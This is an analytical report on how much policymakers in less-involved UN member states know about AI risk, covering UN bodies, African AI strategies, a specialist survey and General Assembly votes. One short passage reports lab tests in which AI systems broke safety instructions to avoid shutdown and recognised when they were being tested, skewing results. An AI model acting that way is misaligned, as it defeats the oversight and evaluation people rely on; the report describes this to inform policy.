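# AI safety awareness among policymakers in less-involved UN member states, and how to build it

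## What AI safety means at the UN, and which states are less involved

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from misuse, malfunction, loss of human control and AI's effects on society. Governments began to write international principles for AI around 2019, and since 2023 some have met at summits on the risks of the most advanced AI. Most of the 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) had little part in either. The early texts came largely from groups of big or rich economies and from meetings where the host chose whom to invite. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat and a vote, set up two bodies meant to serve all of them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 members who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly conference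 open to every government.

"Safety" has no fixed meaning at the UN. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, notes that technical standards bodies have no agreed definition of the word. The General Assembly tends to use it within the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", and to link that phrase to sustainable development. A delegate who calls for safe AI may therefore be thinking of online child abuse, while a researcher who does the same may be thinking of a system that nobody can switch off. Both concerns fit the definition above.

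### The main kinds of harm

In misuse, a person uses a working system for a harmful purpose. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), people have made sexualised deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images) from pictures of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South.

An AI malfunction can cause harm without anyone intending it. The Panel recounts congressional testimony from a mother whose 14-year-old son had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. When the boy disclosed severe distress, the system stayed in character and did not suggest professional help or alert an adult, and he took his own life. This is a parent's testimony and not a court's finding, but it describes a product that was built to keep users engaged and had no working response to a child in danger.

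Some harm comes from AI systems that work as their makers intended. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The same technology can evidently have different effects under different institutions, and the Panel concedes that most evidence on the impacts of AI comes from high-income, English-language settings. Neither result is much of a guide for a finance ministry in a poor country.

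Loss of control is the least familiar of the four. It means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests show that the behaviour can occur, but give little indication of how often it would occur elsewhere. They are also getting harder to interpret, because leading systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can produce misleading results. The Panel concludes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating.

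Worries about loss of control are mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Very few countries make them. The Panel counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world, and private firms built 91% of the total. In spring 2026 one advanced model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. Developers gave only a select group of organisations access to models of this kind. Governments outside that group depend on what the developers choose to tell them, and so do most governments inside it, to a lesser degree.

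### Three parts of awareness

Awareness of a risk can mean knowing about it, judging it relevant to one's own state, or being able to act on it, and an official may be aware in one sense but not another. The Panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that runs over mobile money platforms in local languages. Someone at a telecommunications ministry may know that AI makes fraud easier but still regard it as a rich-country problem until she learns that AI models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Even then, she may be unable to act because she does not know whether her ministry, the central bank or the police could require anything of the company behind the model.

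The remedy depends on which of these is missing. A lecture on deepfakes doesn't help an official who already knows about them but has no legal power. The Panel's finding is mostly about ability. It found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Kawamori interviewed the Panel's co-chairs for UN News in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*. One of them, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, emphasized knowledge instead and wanted more governments to understand the scenarios for how AI might develop.

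No worldwide count of awareness in any of these senses stands behind the figures that people usually quote. Those figures count signatures.

### The count of 118 states

The best-known number is 118. To get it, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI took seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and checked which governments had endorsed each:

- the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (2019)
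- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- the statement of ministers of the G7, seven rich democracies (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit, in Britain (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration, from the second (2024)

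| Initiatives to which a state was party | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 21 |
| 0 | 118 |

Almost all the states with none are in three of the UN's regional groups. They include 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The only other one is among the 23 Eastern European states, and there are none among the 29 in the group of Western European and other states.

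The seven states at the top are the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other state could have reached the full score. The G20 principles also came from a group with a fixed membership. A zero therefore partly reflects who was invited, and does not show that a government considered AI risk and chose not to engage.

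The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI said that its study excluded UN processes, namely UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and one on capacity-building. It also excluded regional work, including the African Union's continental AI strategy and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' guide to AI governance. It did not count a state as involved if the state took part only through its membership of the European Union or the African Union. In its slides on the study, the body added that nine of the 118 states in the zero row are among the top 60 AI nations, so the row includes some countries with an AI sector.

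Later publications have repeated the number in looser terms. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) fairly describes the 118 as "completely absent" from the seven initiatives. The Panel, which took the figure from the UN's trade and development body, wrote in July 2026 that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That goes beyond the figure, which counts only endorsements up to 2024. It was also out of date within days, when delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva for the Dialogue. Only 75 states had joined any of the seven initiatives, so even if all of them sent delegations, at least 88 or so of the 163 must have come from the 118 (a couple fewer if the total includes observers that are not UN members).

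### Why a list of the big powers will not do

Canada and Japan are party to all seven initiatives, so the term "less-involved states" cannot mean every country outside the US, the UK, the EU and China.

A second tally, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), shows the mismatch more clearly. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced the index, which covers 40 countries, in February 2025. Its section on government engagement covers five items: the Bletchley and Seoul texts, two documents from summits on responsible military AI, and attendance at the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced systems). Six countries have all five: the US, the UK, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Canada lacks only one of the military documents. China has two of the five, the same number as Chile and India. Fifteen of the 40 countries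 have none, and seven of these are EU members, including Denmark and Sweden.

Signatures measure diplomatic participation, which is only loosely related to power or to attention at home. China is heavily involved in AI despite having only two marks out of five, and Denmark has the EU's AI law and institutions behind it. The term "less-involved states" is best used as a description of UN members outside the US, the UK, the EU and China that also take little part in international work on AI safety. Which states take little part is a matter of judgement, and the answer changes from year to year.

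The newer index cannot settle this, because it hardly covers the states in question. South Africa is the only African country among the 40. The World Internet Conference cites the six-country result next to the 118 as a similar finding, but Zeng also co-led that report. It also describes all five items as texts that states have "signed", although one was a meeting and two concerned military AI. The index does show that in early 2025 none of the 40 governments had a strategy for existential risks from AI, meaning threats to human survival, so the well-connected states were not obviously ahead on the gravest risks.

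### The forums open to every state

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The resolution created both the Panel and the Dialogue, which heads of state had promised in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024.

The Panel's members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for governments. Eight of the 40 come from Africa, including Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Uganda, and one comes from Saint Kitts and Nevis. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel. When it released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) announced a first comprehensive report for 2027, and thematic briefs are to appear in between. Newcomers often confuse this work with a separate series that Bengio also leads, in which the General Assembly has no role.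 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the states at the Bletchley summit mandated that series, and that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Sources differ on attendance. The United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, gives the same figure, along with more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports representatives from more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. The gap may arise because a "representative" of a country could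 be a company's employee or an academic, though the EU page does not explain its method. The figure to use for government participation is 163, but it measures only presence, since a delegation can be one diplomat from the state's permanent mission (its standing office at the UN) who covers a dozen other subjects.

The outcome of the two days was a summary by the co-chairs, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists them: AI holds promise for development if states build capacity and weigh the risks; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, especially children's, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. Loss of control is not among the four, although the Panel's report, presented at the same meeting, contained a clear warning about it. States' written submissions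 to the Dialogue are a better guide to their priorities than the co-chairs' summary.

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with the UN's yearly forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, one of the smallest UN members, and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, one of the six states that have every mark in the 40-country index. Small delegations can also take on lesser roles. Before the Geneva meeting, its co-chairs invited member states to volunteer to chair thematic discussions, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported.

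### What these bodies can decide

By design, the Dialogue and the Panel have very little power to regulate AI. The Dialogue's mandate, quoted on CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* page, is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to hold open discussions. The mandate does not let the Dialogue adopt binding rules, prohibit a use of AI or make a developer open its systems to inspection. The Panel's role is scientific, not regulatory (UN News, 2026), and it must stay "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It can tell a government that safeguards are failing, but recommending a particular law would be outside its remit.

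The General Assembly can do somewhat more. Its resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations to states, but it can also create bodies, as it did in 2025, and open negotiations on a treaty. Any binding agreement on AI through the UN would need a separate decision to open such negotiations. In the Assembly, a state in the zero row has the same vote as a G7 member.

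## How much policymakers in these states know and say about AI risk

How a government votes on AI depends partly on what its officials understand about the risks. The evidence of their understanding is indirect. Two researchers have read what African governments publish about AI, a team in Geneva has surveyed 17 specialists, and the UN has ranked the priorities in written submissions to the Dialogue. This work shows what officials say and prioritize but reveals very little about what they know, because none of it involved asking a representative group of officials about AI risk.

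### What African governments write and say

The most detailed evidence is about Africa. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read in full 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. They also read in full the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the AU's continental strategy. They rated, among other things, how strongly each document presents AI as a route to development and how prominent safety is in it.

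All 13 strategies have a "high" rating for development, and so do the speeches of nine of the ten governments (Morocco's have a "medium"). The safety ratings vary much more.

| | Safety in the strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
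| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin | Low | – |
| Egypt | Low | – |
| Mauritania | Low | – |
| Senegal | Low | – |
| Uganda | – | Low |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

Six of the 13 national strategies rate low on attention to safety, as do the speeches of four of the ten governments. Only Nigeria and Morocco rate high for their strategies, and only Morocco does for its speeches.

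Nine countries appear in both sets of documents. The speech and strategy ratings agree for four of them. The speeches rate lower than the strategy for another four and higher only for South Africa.

Ethiopia has one of the widest gaps between its strategy and its leaders' public statements on AI safety. The strategy rates medium-high on safety, but in 2026 the Ethiopian Broadcasting Corporation reported the prime minister's view under the headline "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI". Iluobe and Selvan call Ethiopia a "development champion", meaning that its government presents AI mainly as a source of growth. Nigeria's gap is as wide, though its strategy rates higher. That strategy includes a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories, but the government's speeches rate only medium on safety, and the government ties AI to its goal of building a trillion-dollar economy.

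Ethiopia's strategy discusses AI risk more than its leaders' speeches do, and the different purposes of strategies and speeches probably explain much of the gap. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to include aspirations beyond what a government can soon carry out, and that the content of a speech depends on the occasion and the audience. Still, the strategy shows that somebody in the Ethiopian government wrote, or at least approved, passages on safety. That person may be easier to work with than the prime minister's office.

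The essay describes countries in a way that matches their speeches more closely than their strategies. It lists Ethiopia among the countries that concentrate on adoption and South Africa among those that give more weight to governance, although Ethiopia's strategy has the higher safety rating. People who cite the essay should specify whether they mean the speeches or the strategies.

### Why a high safety rating is not attention to frontier AI

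The safety rating measures how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are in a document. A strategy could score highly by covering data protection, biased algorithms and cybersecurity at length, without mentioning advanced systems that escape human control.

Iluobe and Selvan distinguish proximate risks from structural ones. Proximate risks are near-term harms from existing systems, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural risks include the concentration of AI-enabled power in a few states or companies, the erosion of democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. They designed their coding to separate the two, but they published a single scale from low to high, so readers can't tell from the ratings alone whether Nigeria's "high" includes any structural risk.

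The evidence here is limited to Iluobe and Selvan's written summary. They found that when governments raise safety, they overwhelmingly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job disruption. Sustained discussion of structural risks was largely absent. Morocco is a partial exception, since they judge that it has gone further than any other African country in emphasising the risks of advanced AI, but they quote no Moroccan text to show what it has said.

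Kenya's strategy is harder to fit into Iluobe and Selvan's scheme. It discusses the power of foreign platforms and "data colonialism", roughly the extraction of a country's data by outsiders for their own profit. Iluobe and Selvan mention this while describing attention to proximate risks, but they define dependence on foreign technology and concentrated power as structural risks. So African governments may pay more attention to questions of power than the essay suggests, even if they rarely mention loss of control. The essay's conclusion that structural risks are "seemingly given no attention at all" is too strong given its own findings on Kenya and Morocco.

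There is also no reason to think this gap is unique to Africa. Iluobe and Selvan studied no countries outside Africa for comparison, and they accept that Africa is not alone in putting adoption before governance. The 40-country index described earlier found no government with a strategy for existential risks, and most of those countries were richer and better connected.

The ratings are fairly weak evidence. Iluobe and Selvan assigned them in an essay that argues for more attention to safety, and they report no test of whether another reader would have given the same ratings. The 35 documents cover ten governments and the AU, about three each, so a country's rating may depend on a handful of speeches. They also kept only statements in which AI was the main subject, so a finance minister's warning about AI-driven fraud in a speech on banking would not have counted. They had to leave out some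 other material because of language.

The choice of countries has the opposite effect. Most African states have no AI strategy, so those in the sample are among the most engaged on the continent, and Iluobe and Selvan infer that the picture elsewhere is probably worse. That inference is reasonable for what governments have written down, but less secure for what officials know, since a ministry without a strategy can still employ someone who understands the risks.

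The sample does include less-involved states. Only six of the 54 African states had joined any of the seven initiatives behind the figure of 118, so at least seven of the 13 countries with strategies had joined none.

### A survey of 17 specialists

For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, an applied research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues conducted interviews and surveyed 17 diplomats, policymakers, technical experts, academics and others. They mostly report percentages, which suggest more precision than such small numbers of people can support.

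| Finding | Reported share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about catastrophic AI risk is 6 or more out of 10 | 82% | 14 of 17 |
| Loss of control or malfunction would have a high or very high impact | 59% | 10 of 17 |
| The lack of a regional framework holds Latin America back | 77.8% | 7 of 9 |
| Chance that Latin American AI standards converge in 2–3 years is 2 out of 5 | 55.6% | 5 of 9 |

The figure of nine Latin Americans is an inference, as all the percentages for that group are multiples of one ninth.

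These 17 were not typical policymakers. Twelve described their positions as advisory or consultative, and the other five drafted or implemented policy, took final decisions or served as technology ambassadors. All had agreed to answer questions about catastrophic AI risk, and people who find the subject silly presumably decline such invitations. Ebner and colleagues had particular trouble finding Africans who would take part. They also chose four of the most digitally advanced countries for their Latin American case study: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay. Argentina and Brazil belong to the G20, so neither is among the 118 states.

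The diplomats' answers matter most for work at the UN. A few diplomats, and nobody else, said they were less worried because they believed governments and institutions could manage the risks, and all of them had below-average worry scores. Ebner and colleagues put this group at 20% of respondents. 20% of 17 people isn't a whole number, but the figure would be three people if 15 explained their scores. Diplomats overall also rated their regions' capacity to anticipate risks slightly higher than the full group did, at 5.83 out of 10 compared with 5.41.

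Diplomats may have a better idea of what institutions can do, or people who negotiate for a living may come to trust negotiation. Three people are too few to settle the question, but anyone who briefs a diplomatic mission should be prepared to meet an official who has heard of the risk and assumes that somebody is managing it. More facts about AI capabilities would not necessarily change that official's mind, because she trusts the institutions.

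Ebner and colleagues also asked respondents to rate seven kinds of risk. Military use had the highest rating for severity and loss of control or malfunction the lowest, although ten of the 17 still rated the latter's impact high or very high. Combining severity with the probability of each risk in the respondent's region over five years gave this order:

1. military use
2. cyber disruption of critical infrastructure
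3. disinformation and socioeconomic disruption, tied
5. escalation of hostility between states
6. loss of control or malfunction
7. help with biological threats

This small group considered loss of control a serious danger but ranked it below several others. When the ranking also accounted for how well the regions could manage each risk, disinformation and socioeconomic disruption moved up to joint second. One interviewee thought such problems looked easier to govern than technical failures but were harder in practice, because they depend on how people and institutions behave.

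Several interviewees used "loss of control" to mean that the public had lost control over where AI was going, since a few companies in the United States and China make the key decisions out of view. This political complaint about companies could be entirely justified even if every AI system did exactly what its developer intended. A survey question about whether officials worry about losing control of AI will therefore combine two different fears unless it defines the term.

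Latin American interviewees tended to connect AI with dangers they already knew. One was especially concerned about its use by armed groups. Another thought biological misuse was badly underrated, including the use of AI to create new illicit drugs, but was relaxed about near-term job losses because they thought large-scale AI would need too much energy. When asked about urgent cross-border problems, four of the nine survey respondents pointed to critical infrastructure, organised crime and misinformation. These people readily saw AI risk as relevant to their region, but they were mainly thinking of misuse.

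### What governments put first

The written submissions to the Dialogue cover far more of the world. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 in the six months before the Geneva meeting. According to the UN's account, carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) treat this as a split that global bodies now have to deal with.

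A ranking of priorities can't show that governments don't understand the risks. The consultation form let submitters choose up to four themes from the General Assembly's resolution as their priorities for urgent action, as the OECD's submission (2026) shows. The published ranking presumably counts those choices. If, for example, 60 governments had answered, and all 60 had chosen capacity building and 55 had also chosen safety, capacity building would rank first even though more than nine in ten governments had named safety as urgent. The real gap could be much larger, but neither IT-Online nor Tanner and colleagues report its size.

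A government might also want to build capacity for the sake of safety. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue that safe AI in Asia needs trained regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officials, and that regulators cannot govern a frontier model they cannot evaluate.

The theme's wording supports this reading less well. On its page for the Dialogue, the United Nations describes the theme as bridging AI divides, making AI applications accessible and building capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries. Most of this concerns using and developing AI. A government that wanted a laboratory to test foreign models and one that wanted cheaper computing power would both have chosen the theme, so its first place in the ranking is little evidence of what kind of help governments want.

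The published accounts also break the ranking down only by type of organisation, not by region, so "governments" here could include rich states as well as poor ones. Anyone could answer the call, according to *UN calls for inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, so the governments that did were those with the time and interest. The best way to learn what a particular state asked for is to look for its own submission on the UN's site.

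Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The two continents' regional groups have 108 member states. Even if all of those governments had sent a submission, more than 600 others must have come from companies, universities, civil society and individuals there. So the preference for safety among non-government submitters is unlikely to be purely Western. Many less-involved states probably have people who rank safety higher than their foreign ministry does. It is unclear how many states this applies to, because "Asia" includes China, India and Japan.

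### What leaders gave their time to in 2026

At the Dialogue, governments' priorities looked much as they had in the submissions. According to CADE, the co-chairs' summary records calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and for countries to develop and govern AI instead of just gaining access to it. Aneja and Gupta add that the agenda put opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights, and that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussion.

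That absence suggests that governments don't raise all their concerns in one forum. In a survey by Ebner and colleagues that included diplomats, respondents rated military use the gravest risk. Governments often discuss weapons in other forums, and they may prefer not to discuss their own surveillance at all.

Leaders in these states are already interested in AI. In July 2026 President Paul Kagame of Rwanda helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 members that brings heads of state together with technology executives and the heads of UN agencies. Tanner and colleagues list Namibia, Nigeria and Togo among the countries represented. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. About a week earlier El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Dialogue, had joined a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths,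 along with Costa Rica and Panama. These choices fit what Iluobe and Selvan found in speeches, which is that leaders make time for AI, chiefly as a matter of infrastructure and growth.

### Asia, the Pacific, the Caribbean and the Arab states

There is much less evidence on the rest of the less-involved states. Just before the Geneva meeting, Bąk and colleagues wrote that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific were struggling to keep pace with foreign technology and that the region had "barely moved the needle" on discussing catastrophic and existential risk. They know the region, but this is their opinion, and they offer no survey or count of documents to support it. Taken literally, the claim is also too broad, since Japan, Singapore and South Korea are among the six countries that received every mark in the 40-country index. It is more credible for the Southeast Asian countries their article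 focuses on.

Iluobe and Selvan's sample includes three members of the Arab League, none of them in the Gulf or the Levant. Morocco's strategy has a high safety rating, and Egypt's and Mauritania's have low ones. These ratings vary as widely as those in the whole African sample, so it is unwise to guess an Arab state's position from its neighbours'.

Neither the African study nor the Geneva survey reports results for any island state in the Pacific or the Caribbean. Saint Kitts and Nevis has a member on the Panel and will co-chair the next Dialogue, but this is evidence about only two people. Researchers would need to interview ministry staff in such a state to learn whether anyone there knows as much as those two do.

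## Deciding whether to work with less-involved states, and with which first

A funder who wants to reduce the risks of AI could pay for briefings in Lusaka or for staff in Washington, and often can't afford both. People who favour working with less-involved states argue that these states have votes and chairmanships that matter at the UN, can mediate between larger powers, write their own laws and purchasing rules, and are harmed by AI systems they did not build. Each of these claims has some merit, but they support different kinds of work, and some are much stronger than others.

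### What votes and chairs have achieved

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian nominee. According to the UN (2026) meeting record, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". AP (2026) quotes her as saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate." She added that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

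The Panel went ahead despite the objection and published its first report less than five months later. So a majority of states can set up a UN body that the leading AI power opposes, but can't make that power cooperate. US allies in Europe and Asia also voted in favour, so the vote is weak evidence of what less-involved states could do without them. The margin was 115 votes, so no single small state's vote changed the outcome.

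A closer vote came in late November 2026 in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions and includes every member state. The committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A Russian account, CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), gives 42 abstentions. Either way, the draft would have failed if 12 of its supporters had voted no.

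The draft affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian AI and supports the Panel and the Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union complained that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, Norway and Switzerland, which had welcomed the Panel in February, voted against the draft. The full Assembly was due to vote on it in December.

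Zambia's delegation said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. Funders might have addressed that complaint with a travel fund, but not with a briefing on loss of control.

These majorities also decide wording, sometimes in ways a safety advocate would dislike. In November 2024 the same committee voted on a text about information technology. An EU proposal to restore deleted references to international law lost by 100 votes to 66, as the UN's *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality* records. A US amendment using language from the Global Digital Compact lost by 107 to 57. Anyone who helps small states gain influence at the UN should expect them to use it for their own purposes.

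Holding an office gives a small state more influence than its single vote does. Costa Rica and Spain jointly led the negotiations on the resolution that created the Panel and the Dialogue. But a chair has to serve the whole membership. Other delegations would probably have objected if the co-chairs in Geneva had added loss of control to their summary without support from the floor.

### Mediation, national law and harm

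There is little evidence that small states can mediate disagreements over AI. The resolution that Costa Rica and Spain steered passed by consensus in August 2025, so the two countries presumably settled some disagreements, but six months later the United States was calling the result an overreach. No small state had resolved the disagreement between the United States and China by September 2026, when, CNews reports, the US representative at the Security Council opposed global governance of AI and China's called for limits and close cooperation.

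Mediation within a region looks more promising. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) argues that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) acts as a buffer between American, European and Chinese rules. ASEAN's voluntary guide on AI gives members a shared vocabulary, so a small member can avoid adopting one power's model outright. This is an interpretation of ASEAN's policy, and the paper does not measure whether any government resisted pressure because of the guide.

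The claim about national law is easier to check, because the bills exist. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes four consolidated AI bills that passed their second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives on 3 December 2024. One would require risk assessment and impose penalties, but it doesn't sort AI systems by level of risk as the EU's law does. A Kenyan bill of 2023 would create a society for robotics and AI and require licences, and critics say it lacks effective means of enforcement. A knowledgeable adviser could improve both bills without approval from the US or Chinese government.

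However, draft policies and bills may never take effect. South Africa published a draft national AI policy in April 2026 that included an AI safety research institute. The government withdrew it after readers found citations that an AI system had made up, according to Cai and Guan. In Mexico, more than 60 AI bills have come before the Senate since 2018, but none has led to a dedicated AI law.

Governments can set purchasing rules without passing a new law. A health ministry that buys a diagnostic system can ask for test results in local languages, prompt notice of failures, and the right to end the contract. Small buyers may not get these terms. Cambodia's AI market relies mainly on products from Chinese and Japanese firms, and Cai and Guan warn that regulators have very little ability to enforce rules where suppliers determine the data flows and technical standards. They recommend contract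 clauses against lock-in and procurement guidelines that a whole region can share.

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) uses Myanmar as a precedent for the harm AI could do in countries that don't build it. Less than 1% of Myanmar's people were online in 2011, and roughly 44% were by 2020. People used the new platforms, all built abroad, to spread hate speech that made ethnic violence worse. Abungu and colleagues expect more capable AI to do the most damage where institutions are weak, armed conflict recurs and the economy depends on cheap labour. Companies in rich countries might, for instance, automate the telemarketing and IT work they now send abroad.

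Myanmar is a case about social media, and the effects of future AI are forecasts, but a government can see why it should prepare without accepting the whole forecast. Exposure to a harm gives a state a reason to care but no power over the companies that cause it, so this argument supports work on protection at home much more strongly than efforts to influence frontier AI development.

### The case against

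The most serious objection is that these governments have no authority over the companies that build frontier AI. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, was principal researcher for the UN advisory body that produced the count of 118 states, so he is hardly hostile to the UN. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman 2026) observes that a small number of private firms, based in a few jurisdictions, decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to keeping their own digital laws in line with international law, but they only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. A minister in a less-involved state could fully understand the risk of losing control of AI and still have no means of delaying a release in California.

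The states that are easiest to persuade also tend to have the least to give up. Chesterman notes that in the talks on autonomous weapons, governments more able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on these weapons and five opposed it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the US supported a resolution on military AI more broadly in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025 because it feared a "global governance regime". Adding more small states to majorities like these would not regain US support.

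The UN is also short of money. Members owed a record $1.57 billion to its regular budget at the end of 2025, and the Secretary-General warned that it could run out of cash by July 2026, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026). It is therefore unlikely to pay for inspectors or testing laboratories, even if its members voted for them.

Abungu and colleagues want governments in poor countries to take advanced AI seriously, but accept that poverty, conflict and weak institutions take up much of those governments' attention and resources. In Rwanda and Kenya, roughly a third of people use the internet. A telecommunications official who spends a week learning about misaligned AI has a week less to work on connections, fraud or power cuts, and the loss falls on the public she serves, not the funder.

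A new rule in the United States or China could bind frontier developers directly, whereas thirty well-informed ministries elsewhere could not. The US government can also restrict exports of the chips those developers need. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that starts in a frontier laboratory, even a small chance of securing such a rule may be worth more than near-certain success in a dozen smaller capitals.

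### Replies, and the objections that survive

Chesterman considers perhaps the strongest argument for involving more states to be that an effective regime will eventually have to be global, because bad actors can move or hide their location, as terrorists and hackers do. He notes that human rights rules grew out of commitments that many states joined and that required little of them at first. That took much of the twentieth century, and he doubts there will be as much time with AI. The argument therefore supports involving more states in the long run, but offers little support for doing so in the next two or three years.

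Policy gains in Washington can also be reversed. In January 2025 the Biden administration put controls on the weights (the trained parameters) of some advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. A funder should discount the value of a win there to account for this risk. But governments and policies also change in less-involved states such as Zambia, so the risk of reversal in Washington isn't enough on its own to justify working in those states instead.

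Some organizations have less choice about where to work than the objection assumes. A development agency whose mandate is to help poor countries can't lobby Congress, and a research group in Nairobi would have few advantages there. They are choosing between AI and other subjects in the same countries. The objection does apply to a foundation that can spend anywhere and cares only about loss of control in the near future. Such a foundation should probably begin with the countries that build frontier AI, unless someone can show that influence costs far less elsewhere.

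The weakness of UN bodies counts against plans that depend on a UN treaty, but it is irrelevant to domestic measures such as a Nigerian law, a hospital contract in Ghana or a central bank's plan for dealing with AI-driven fraud.

The objection about urgent duties also still holds, and it should affect which states are chosen. Nigerian legislators already have four AI bills in front of them and must spend time on AI anyway, so taking good advice would add little to their work. A ministry with no AI work under way would have to drop something else to make time for it.

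### Criteria for choosing states

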